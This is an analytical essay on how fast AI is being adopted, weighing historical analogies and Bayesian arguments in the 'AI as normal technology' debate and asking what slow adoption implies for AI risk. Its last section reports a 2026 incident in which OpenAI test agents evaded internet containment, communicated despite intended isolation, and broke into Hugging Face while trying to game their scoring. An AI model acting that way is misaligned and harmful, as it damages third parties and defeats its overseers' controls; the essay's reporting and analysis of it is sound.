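Other evidence on how heavily people use AI is mixed. The share of ChatGPT users who pay fell from 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025 because the number of free users grew faster. Epoch AI used another of Altman's statements to estimate that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024. Longer answers account for some of that growth. Gallup's measure, which is easier to interpret, is the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a week. It rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in mid-2025 and 32% in August 2026.

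### Uses where mistakes are dangerous

*AI as Normal Technology* used hospitals and risk prediction to support its claim that safety slows adoption. A later American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors were using AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this total includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

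Growth of one percentage point in a year is very slow, and it counts against the AI Futures Project's argument that doctors who consult chatbots on their own would set the pace of adoption. Doctors could already do this without permission in 2024, yet few had started. However, the survey predates today's models, which are much stronger than those of 2024. Even a rapid rise since then would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They think asking AI for a second opinion is sensible, because an unreliable tool can still catch errors. Their prediction is about AI that makes the decision, which they expect liability and regulation to hold back.

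The task data from Bick and colleagues fit the same pattern, though they show less about the cause. Adoption is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve physical work or direct contact with people and equipment. Some of these tasks concern care or safety, where liability may discourage use. But chatbots are also of little help with physical tasks such as lifting a patient, and a survey of who uses AI cannot show whether low adoption comes from legal obstacles or a lack of usefulness.

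### Output, pay and jobs

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with individual workers and reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller when researchers observed ordinary use. More than 70% of the experiments involved simple, well-defined tasks, which probably inflated the measured gains.

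The gains look much smaller across a whole economy. If AI raises output by 15–30% during 6.3% of working hours, total output rises by about 0.9–1.9%. Workers say they save 2.2% of their hours, which is a little above this range. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, 2.2% comes to about 0.6 percentage points a year, not far below what Oliner and Sichel credited to information technology in the boom of the late 1990s. That would be a large effect for a technology that people use so little, but it assumes that workers judge their savings correctly and use the time to produce more, and neither is certain.

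According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even where individual employees became more productive. Open-source software developers, however, spent more of their time writing code and less managing projects.

Danish records show that chatbots have had little effect on workers' pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked chatbot use to administrative data and, according to Esposito and Zhang, could rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. In their 2025 summary of the research, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the limit at 1%. Chatbots may still be useful, since a worker can save time without earning more or going home earlier.

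Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that U.S. output per hour had risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to grow faster, but a small set of industries produced most of the gains and AI adoption explained little of the increase. The productivity surge of the 1920s, by contrast, reached almost every manufacturing industry. Fortune (2026) describes as modest an earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. Productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so if the estimate is right, AI accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in those two years.

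Esposito and Zhang compared employment across 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did not lose significantly more jobs at existing workplaces than the others, or gain more at new ones. Their losses were slightly larger, but the difference was 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance.

To interpret the flat payroll data, Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy in which AI computing suddenly becomes 50% more efficient. If existing businesses need time to expand, paid hours fall by 4.6% at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23%, too little to see in payroll data. Together, the simulation and the data rule out a sudden shock of that size. But payrolls would also look flat if AI had no effect on jobs, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. Flat payrolls therefore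 don't favor slow diffusion over no effect, and people who cite them as confirmation of the normal-technology view are claiming too much.

Differences between the two explanations should appear first within occupations, among people just starting out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. According to Esposito and Zhang, a tracker from the data company Revelio Labs that uses the same method showed a gap of 20% by August 2026. If AI caused this, it had a large effect on one group within four years. The Danish records show no similar effect. Chance and local conditions could explain part of the difference between the two countries, so the question is open.

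### Which account predicted what

Neither side published numerical forecasts that these data could confirm or refute, so one can only compare the data with what each account would have led a reader to expect.

People who believe AI is spreading at record speed expected individuals to adopt it quickly, without waiting for their employers, and they were right. Appel and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, credited AI's "unprecedented adoption speed" partly to the fact that it runs on existing equipment and that people can use it by typing or speaking. The claim of unprecedented speed holds for use at home, but at work AI has spread faster than the internet did only if the count for AI starts in 2022. Their data on businesses also show an obstacle of a kind that earlier technologies faced. Companies that want AI to do complex work have to gather the right information for it, which for some may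 mean costly changes to their records and organisation.

The normal-technology view also led people to expect, correctly, that use would stay shallow and that employers would change little. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. The view was less accurate about the first years of uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI feels faster than the internet did because people in the 1990s went online gradually, as computers became affordable, connections improved and they picked up some experience at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature now reaches everyone at once, and each user has to decide immediately whether to use it. They think that removing this wait has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, but the surveys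 suggest that it removed several years from the early part of the adoption curve.

Some supporters make the case in terms that no measurement could contradict. In a talk published in November 2026 (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel called the adoption of generative AI so far completely normal and even boring. He describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads, early users show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. This describes technology adoption well, but it fits the computer's 16 years and the internet's six equally well, so it can't be used to predict whether AI adoption will be fast or slow.

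Use of AI may deepen even if the technology doesn't improve. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who use it for one task are more likely to use it for others. They suggest that learning the tool on an obvious use takes a one-time effort, after which workers can easily try it elsewhere. How fast this happens matters more to the normal-technology view than the number of users. If the share of working hours with AI keeps following the S-curve of the past two years, with a *k* of about 0.26, it will reach half of all hours in about 2036, fourteen years after ChatGPT's release. With a *k* of 0.4 the date is 2033, and with 0.2 it is about 2040. Motors took about 35 years from their first use in a factory to reach half of factory power. An hour with AI counts the same in these figures whether or not the job has been redesigned, and the figures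 for electric motors have the same weakness.

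## Whether the historical evidence is independent of machine-learning evidence

Surveys of AI use cover less than four years, so anyone who forecasts a change lasting decades still has to rely on the history of older technologies. If that history is independent of machine-learning evidence, the case for the normal-technology view is much stronger. A reader who cannot judge research on AI systems, or who distrusts what AI companies publish, could then ignore the machine-learning evidence and still conclude that change will probably be slow.

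The historical and machine-learning evidence could be independent in three senses: researchers gathered them separately, their errors have no common cause, or each bears on the forecast without needing an assumption that only the other can support. They are clearly independent in the first sense, since officials counted the electric motors in American factories in 1909, decades before machine learning existed.

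### Errors with a common cause

Elliott Sober's *Independent Evidence about a Common Cause* (1989) explains when two reports count as independent. Suppose two people say they saw a fire. Their reports will tend to agree, because a real fire would cause both. They are independent if, once we know whether there was a fire, learning what one person reported doesn't help us predict what the other reported. If each witness is four times as likely to report a fire when there is one as when there is not, two independent reports favour a fire by 16 to 1. If the second witness only repeats the first, the two reports together favour a fire by only 4 to 1.

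Economic history and machine-learning research are independent in the sense that an error in one, such as a mistake in Kendrick's productivity index, has no cause in common with an error in the other, such as a flawed AI benchmark. But the historical accounts that people cite are not all independent of one another, because many repeat a single source.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, but they work through only one case, factory electrification. They cite David (1990) and a BBC article by Tim Harford on the subject. David drew on Devine for how factories had rearranged their machines. The economist Paul Krugman writes that other commentators on AI, including Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch, have also been "leaning hard" on electrification. These writers all rely on the electrification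 of American industry, so together they provide one historical case.

David's wording has also become more definite as it has been repeated. He imagined people in 1900 remarking that dynamos were everywhere but in the statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses the phrase to describe the economy for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. David believed roughly the same thing, but the quotation is not a separate observation from anyone who was there.

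Repeated evidence from one source can be worth at least as much as varied evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) with a model of unreliable instruments. Suppose an instrument works perfectly with probability *r* and otherwise gives random answers, with probability *a* of a "yes". Two yeses multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by the following amounts.

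| | Two readings from one instrument | One reading from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| *r* = 0.2, *a* = 0.2 | 7.25 | about 5.1 |

In the second row, the instrument is probably broken, but broken instruments rarely give positive results, so repeated positive results from the same instrument are a sign that it works. Positive results from two different instruments are weaker evidence that either one works.

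The exception does not help the popular citations of David, because those writers did not re-examine the history. Economists did re-examine it, but the later work of David and Wright and of Ristuccia and Solomou was less favourable to electricity than David's first account.

David (1989) turned to electricity while trying to understand why computers had not raised productivity, and reported that each main feature of the puzzle had "a striking historical precedent" around 1900. Anyone who searches the past for a technology with a late payoff will probably find one. This doesn't make his account of electricity wrong, but the case cannot show how common late payoffs are. The data sets of Comin and his co-authors are better evidence for that because they cover many technologies, although they mostly measure when technologies arrived, not how work was reorganised around them.

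### The similarity premise

Even a perfect historical record is evidence about AI only if AI resembles the technologies it covers. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that it does. Here, "the similarity premise" means the narrower claim that the causes that delayed past technologies also apply to AI.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much work the premise does. Let the chance that AI's economic impact is slow be 0.9 if the premise holds and 0.3 if it does not. The second figure is above zero because AI could be slow for reasons of its own, such as a shortage of chips. If *p* is the probability of the premise, then

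chance of slow impact = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8 this gives 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. With *p* = 0.4 it gives 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54.

Now suppose that all of the historical evidence went into the first figure. Before reading any history, a person thought that a technology like the earlier ones had a 0.6 chance of slow impact, and the case histories raised this to 0.9. The contribution of history is the difference between the two totals:

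[0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)] − [0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)] = 0.3*p*

| Probability of the premise | Forecast without the history | Forecast with the history | Contribution of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Someone who gives the premise a probability of 0.4 and has studied all the evidence on electrification reaches the same forecast, 0.54, as someone who gives it 0.8 and has studied none of that evidence. If the premise is certainly false, even the best historical evidence adds nothing to the forecast.

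The historical evidence also makes the forecast more sensitive to news about AI. A discovery that lowers *p* by 0.1 lowers the forecast by 0.03 without the historical evidence and by 0.06 with it, because that evidence widens the gap between the forecast if AI resembles past technologies and the forecast if it doesn't. So a reader can't rely on the historical record to protect the forecast from surprises in machine learning.

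The example simplifies in two ways. It holds *p* fixed while the person reads history, but good history can also raise *p*, because a cause that delayed several unlike technologies is more likely to delay the next one. It also gives *p* one value, although AI will change during the decades the forecast covers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan's comments as predicting a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is his view, the premise has to hold for those later systems as well as for today's, and it is less certain for the later ones.

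### When a comparison is a good argument

Philosophers of science have asked what justifies reasoning from one case to a similar one. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each. She called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the features we don't yet know whether they share the neutral analogy. Her terms apply to factories and AI roughly as follows.

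| Feature | Electric power in factories | AI in firms | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every industry can use it | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Users must give up costly buildings and machines that still work | Yes | Mostly no | Negative |
| Most of the gain comes only after firms reorganise | Yes | Not yet known | Neutral |
| People have to do the reorganising | Yes | Disputed | Neutral |

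Paul Bartha added in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) that the similarities must be the ones that produced the result in the original case, and that no important difference should give a reason to expect the connection not to hold. Much casual talk about general-purpose technologies fails this test. Factories took so long to benefit from electric power because of the features in the other three rows, not because it was useful in nearly every industry. AI mostly lacks the feature in the second row, so the comparison has to rest on the two rows that nobody has settled.

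John Norton goes further, arguing that an analogy has no force of its own and works only when some fact holds in both cases. Galileo could conclude from spots of light on the dark part of the Moon that it had mountains because sunlight reaches high ground first on both the Earth and the Moon. Someone who knows that fact hardly needs the comparison with the Earth.

The fact linking AI to electricity would be something like "an organisation gets the full benefit of a new tool only after its people have learned and agreed on a new way of working". If this is true of organisations in general, the dynamo is just one example of it. It would then be more useful to argue about whether the fact is true, and whether an AI that can do some of the learning is an exception, than about whether AI is really like electricity.

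### What supports the premise

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for the premise does not depend on machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence to operate and then fell behind its rival Waymo. Officials who answer to the public set these limits, and they would probably restrict a dangerous product however it was built.

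Institutions can also speed up diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electronic commerce benefited from a 2000 American law that gave electronic signatures legal force, and that the use of small drones grew rapidly after regulators set clear rules in 2016. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread new technologies. These findings are good evidence that institutions affect the pace of diffusion, and they are consistent with the large gap in AI use between American and German workers. They are weaker evidence that the pace will be slow, because the same institutions that delayed one technology for decades allowed another to spread with a single rule.

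Other support for slow diffusion does come from machine learning, such as the difficulty of foreseeing how complex models will fail. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor already suspected an infection. The tool looked accurate in tests partly because it relied on the doctor's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for catching such errors to improve, and if they do, this reason for delay will weaken even if hospitals don't change.

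Their doubts about how quickly AI can learn belong here too. They note that a language model can currently learn only a limited set of tasks from a few examples in its instructions, and they think there may be no single breakthrough that extends this to all tasks. Researchers will settle that by building and testing AI systems, not by studying old factory records.

Some arguments depend on facts about both organisations and machine learning. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and many firms will not want to share their data. People who study organisations can confirm that staff leave much of what they know unwritten. But new employees also arrive without this knowledge and usually acquire it within months, so whether lacking it holds AI back for long depends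 on how well AI learns on the job.

The two kinds of support can be put into the earlier example. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that laws, habits and conflicts of interest would be enough to make the premise true however capable AI became. In the remaining 0.6 of cases the premise depends on AI's own weaknesses, and current research suggests a two-thirds chance that those weaknesses last. Then

*p* = 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8

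New results about AI could raise *p* to 1 or lower it to 0.4, but no further. History's contribution, 0.3*p*, would stay between 0.12 and 0.30, and the forecast between 0.54 and 0.90. On these numbers, at least half of what history contributes at *p* = 0.8 would remain whatever machine-learning research found. So the historical evidence is partly independent of machine-learning evidence, and the minimum of 0.4 determines how much. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably set that minimum much higher, and the AI Futures Project much lower, since it expects a sufficiently capable AI to get around many institutional limits.

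*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* advises readers to disregard breakthroughs, which is hard to square with its footnote about recursive self-improvement. Suppose the chance that the normal-technology view is wrong is 0.5 with self-improvement and 0.2 without it. A breakthrough that raised the chance of self-improvement from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the chance that the view is wrong from 0.26 to 0.35. The advice is sound for an ordinary new model, but extending it to a breakthrough that brings self-improvement closer is inconsistent with the footnote.

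The slow deepening of AI use since 2022 is another source of support, but it raises a problem of circularity. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their reading of present adoption as slow "reinforces our assumption about the similarity of AI diffusion" to past technologies. They also say that assumptions and interpretations of evidence strengthen each other within a worldview. Surveys of AI use can be read as showing fast uptake or shallow use. If someone chooses the second reading partly because they already assume AI will spread like past technologies, that reading can't count as fresh evidence for the assumption.

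In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" and not slightly wrong. This implies that they expect their claims to depend on something in common. For example, a worldview might make five claims, each with a probability of 0.8. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are false is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one shared premise supports all of them, the chance is about 20%.

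### Which past to choose

A forecaster who wants a probability from history has to decide which past cases to count. John Venn illustrated the difficulty in the nineteenth century with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis. In his example, nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite predictions about whether Smith would benefit.

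In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that every theory of probability faces the reference class problem, since even people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have to say what they are conditioning on. He concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind and that an unconditional probability is incomplete. On his account, the chance that AI spreads slowly, judging by history, depends on whether we condition on AI being like factory power or like a smartphone, so there is no single number.

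| Comparison | What happened | Forecast for AI | AI fits the comparison if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | Motors took about 35 years to reach half of factory power | Decades | Firms must redesign their work to gain much |
| Consumer software | Social media, search and smartphones took off within years | Years | People gain from it on their own, with devices they already have |
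| Added labour | Miami's labour force grew by 7% within months in 1980 | As fast as developers can supply capable systems | It can fill an existing job with ordinary supervision |
| The Industrial Revolution | Growth was slow for decades but eventually reached rates no economy had sustained before | A slow start, then a lasting break with the past | It changes how fast an economy can keep improving |

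*ai is not normal technology* argues for the second row, on the grounds that social media, search and the smartphone are much closer to AI than the personal computer is. Many people use a chatbot as they use a search engine, but a company that wants AI to handle its insurance claims faces a different task. The same technology can therefore belong in two rows, depending on the use.

The Miami case comes from the Mariel boatlift, when about 125,000 Cubans reached Florida. The economist David Card found in 1990 that the new workers had little effect on the wages or employment of less skilled residents, although others have since disputed the wage result. If labour earns about 0.7 of income, 7% more workers would raise output by roughly 5% even before firms bought them any equipment. Employers already knew how to use new workers, but nobody knows how far that would hold for AI. How quickly AI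 could be supplied would depend on chips and on progress in machine learning.

The Industrial Revolution poses difficulties for both sides of the debate. The Economist's *The AI boom* describes the sustained growth that came with steam, and the later acceleration with electrification, as unprecedented in their own time. An observer in 1750 who averaged over every known technology would have found no example of lasting growth and ruled it out. This is a reason not to treat earlier technologies as a limit on later ones. But the growth took decades to appear, which fits the normal-technology view.

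Historians could add more cases. Krugman thinks electrification is a good choice, but would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by a radical new technology, and to the early end of the computer boom. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) proposes language as the comparison in its title, but returns to electricity and the combustion engine when it discusses productivity. Anyone who chose language would have to forecast the effects of AI from a change that happened before written records.

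One traditional remedy, recommended by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. Few earlier technologies could be used in nearly every industry, and none of them could do a clerk's job or help design its own successor, so a class narrow enough to be useful for AI would have no members. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) makes the point with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

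Thompson also lists normal features of earlier technologies, such as financial bubbles, monopolies, a dangerous early period before regulation, and job losses in some trades with new work in others. AI may well follow all of these patterns, but they are little evidence of how fast it will spread, because a bubble or a monopoly can accompany a technology that spreads in five years as easily as one that takes fifty.

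The choice between the rows could also draw on how often earlier predictions failed. The IMF article notes that railways and computers raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, and concludes that history should make people wary of extreme forecasts. This is a reasonable prior, but *ai is not normal technology* objects that, taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out any change greater than those before it. Both can be right, because a long run of failed predictions lowers the chance that the next one is true without making it negligible. How far a forecaster should move from that prior depends on what is known about AI itself.

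### Forecasts of rapid change

People who expect rapid change usually start from trends in what AI systems can do, but their forecasts also depend on an assumption about the past. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how technology changes over long periods, and only secondarily about technical facts.

Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he used the growth of coal output, which by his reckoning had doubled about every ten years since 1840, as a measure of human progress in general. He later extended his law of acceleration to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown 4,096-fold between 1900 and 2020. It grew about tenfold. Adams had good data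 on a real trend, but no reason to think that it would continue or that coal measured the rest of human life.

Later forecasters were more careful. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, accepts that each technology levels off on an S-curve. He expects a new and steeper curve to replace it each time, keeping overall progress exponential. In making this claim about the history of technology, he assumes that successors will keep arriving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in work from 2009 that Fisher and Severini discuss, made the condition explicit when he argued that radical change was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible.

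A forecast of rapid economic change also depends on improved capabilities changing the economy quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of rapid impact is 0.8 if the capability trend continues and the economy responds quickly, and 0.1 otherwise. If the trend has a 0.7 chance of continuing, and the economy then has a 0.5 chance of responding quickly, the probability that both happen is 0.35. The probability of rapid impact is therefore 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 ≈ 0.35.

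Excellent results from AI laboratories might raise the first chance from 0.7 to 0.95, but the forecast would rise only to about 0.43, because these results are weak evidence of how quickly firms and governments respond. Evidence that raised the second chance from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise the forecast to about 0.47. In this example, machine-learning evidence depends on a premise about institutions, as historical evidence depends on a premise about AI.

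The AI Futures Project relies less on that premise because it expects the decisive adoption to happen inside a few AI companies. It still has to assume that the capability trend will continue despite bottlenecks in those companies' research.

Forecasts of rapid change can also rely on the same underlying evidence. According to Sarma and colleagues, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. They treat these methods as independent, so that agreement among them strengthens the evidence, but warn that all three have serious limitations. Sober's test gives reason for more caution. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all watched the same language models improve, and many read one another's forecasts. If they have misjudged what that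 progress means, the same mistake will affect all three methods.

The surveys also contain assumptions about diffusion. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, since framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. If the rest reflects the time respondents expect deployment to take, then machine-learning experts are assuming a long diffusion lag, and they can't have learned its length from machine learning.

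### The case for independence and the case against

*ai is not normal technology* objects that slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This criticism of the normal-technology view is also the best argument that the historical evidence is independent of machine-learning evidence. If we can learn something about institutions from the delays, the lesson should apply to whatever those institutions adopt next, and applying it doesn't require understanding AI.

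The variety of the cases then matters. Jonah Schupbach argued in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that new evidence is usefully different when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence left open. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. He learned far more by trying powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too, than he would have from a hundred more kinds of pollen.

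Electricity needed wires and new buildings, but technologies without such requirements have also spread slowly. Most workshops in Sialkot ignored a football die that needed neither. Doubts about a technology's value don't fully explain delays either, since hospitals' use of electronic records rose sharply when the government paid for it, although the software had not suddenly improved. French mill owners took decades to organise factories around machines they had already bought. These cases have almost nothing in common technically, but in each of them people had to agree, learn or pay, and AI adoption will depend on the same sort of people.

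The case against independence is that people did the work of adapting in every historical case. A spinning machine could not draw up a better floor plan, and a telephone switch could not rewrite the billing system. The historical record therefore can't show whether organisations change slowly in general or only when people have to do all the work of changing them. Adding tractors, lathes or steamships to the list wouldn't help, because people did the adapting in those cases too. Only observations of AI at work in organisations can distinguish the two explanations, and the results will depend on how capable AI becomes.

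This objection seems right about delays caused by the work of adopting a technology, such as writing software, redesigning procedures and training staff. It is much weaker for delays caused by the need for people's consent, such as when a cutter resists losing pay. A legislature still has to vote, even if AI drafts the bill. Historical evidence can support expecting some delay from the need for consent without evidence from machine learning. It does not show that this need alone is enough to hold back the whole economy for decades, since most of the long historical delays also involved work, immature technology and old equipment.

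Detroit Edison's free engineering and installation in 1905 is at least a partial historical test of what happens when someone else does the work of adopting a technology. It did not change American industry at once, but electric motors faced other obstacles in those years, and one utility had only enough engineers to help a limited number of factories.

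## What slow adoption does and does not imply about AI risk

If AI takes decades to change the economy, one might hope that its dangers will also arrive slowly, giving governments time to deal with them. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, thinks they make this inference. As he reads them, catastrophe would require much more innovation and diffusion than has happened so far, nobody can rush either, and laws that try to prevent a catastrophe now would aim at the wrong targets.

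Written out, the inference from slow adoption to manageable risk has four premises:

1. AI does harm when people deploy it, not while a company is developing it.
2. Deployment is slow wherever mistakes are costly.
3. Slow deployment gives institutions time to notice harm and respond.
4. Institutions use that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor rest only part of their case on this chain. They treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and they explicitly exclude misuse from the chain. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they write that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few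 months behind the best ones. Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because the schools, hospitals and power grids that they describe as under-defended are also slow to adopt defensive tools.

The remaining risks are accidents and harms that build up gradually as use spreads. For these, the premise that deployment is slow has fair support, since few doctors were asking chatbots for second opinions in 2024 and liability still falls on whoever makes the decision. History is more informative about what institutions do with the time that slow deployment gives them.

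### Steamboats and cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation among past races in which companies neglected safety. They argue that companies did so because other people bore the cost, and that the races ended once regulation made the companies bear it. They place the steamboat race in the nineteenth century but do not say how many years the rules took to arrive, and that delay is what matters here.

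A boiler on the steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River in 1816. By 1848, according to John Burke's history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), 233 steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,500 Americans. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The law required inspections but set no standard for boilers to meet, and the explosions continued. In 1852 a second law limited steam pressure and required pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots. Fatal explosions then became much rarer, although the *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in 1865. Congress took 36 years to pass an effective law, partly because many members were reluctant to interfere with private property.

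More than half of American families owned a car by the late 1920s, but Congress did not set safety standards for car makers until 1966. The total number of Americans killed on the roads had passed one million in 1951, and by 1966 more than 50,000 were dying each year. For decades most people blamed drivers for crashes, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody considered safety the manufacturers' responsibility.

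In the intervening time, states introduced driving licences and speed limits, and engineers built better roads. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, and then to 1.1 in 2019. The death rate fell by 3.2% a year before the 1966 law and 3.0% a year after it, so the law had no obvious effect on the long-run trend. However, the rate had been rising slowly for several years before 1966, and the earlier decline might not have resumed without the law.

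Whether slow adoption reduces harm depends on what prompts institutions to act. Suppose a year of use by the whole population does one unit of harm, so that the harm done before a rule arrives is the area under the adoption curve up to that date. On the S-curve from the first section, this is approximately

harm before the rule ≈ (1/*k*) × ln(1 / (1 − *F*))

where *F* is the share of people using the technology when the rule arrives. The table compares slow adoption (*k* = 0.2) with fast adoption (*k* = 0.6), starting from the same 2% of users at launch.

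| When the rule arrives | Harm with slow adoption | Harm with fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years after launch | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| When 60% of people use the technology | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Slow adoption prevents most of the harm if regulators take a fixed number of years to act, but it triples the harm if they wait until the technology is common, as Congress did with cars, because people live with the unregulated version for longer. Real regulators fall somewhere in between. The calculation assumes that harm comes steadily and that people can learn from it, so it doesn't apply to a single disaster too large to recover from.

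Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where explosions and crashes were easy to see, with social media, where it is hard to attribute a harm to a product, researchers still disagree about the effects, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Slow adoption helps much less with the second group, because people can't respond to a harm they haven't recognised.

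They think governments should use the time they have now mainly to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software. In the May essay they call the policy record on this "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure in Washington. Ohm thinks they rely on resilience too much and would rather they addressed the power of the few companies and investors who stand to profit from AI, since that power will make it hard to pass rules that cost them money. Steamboat owners had far less influence than today's largest technology companies, and effective rules for steamboats still took a generation.

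### A harm before adoption

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that no customer had adopted and that OpenAI had never intended to release.

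*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the test's scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They misunderstood the scoring, and according to OpenAI the effort did not improve their scores.

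The investigation mostly covered one week, and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it made no important undisclosed cuts. The counts are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own account of what happened agrees with theirs.

The damage was small compared with a boiler explosion. The agents obtained some private data and passwords from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its customers were unaffected, and Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited so far. The magazine quoted Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, as saying that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done it for years. He thinks the models have become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

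Still, the incident is a counterexample to the premise that AI does harm at deployment and not during development. The premise could hold if "deployment" includes OpenAI giving the agents a task and computers to work on. But the word would then cover one company starting tens of thousands of agents within days, and nothing in the history of factories or telephone exchanges suggests that this is slow. If "deployment" means use by customers, it may well be slow, but harm can happen before it. The inference needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "deployment", which is hard to maintain after July 2026.

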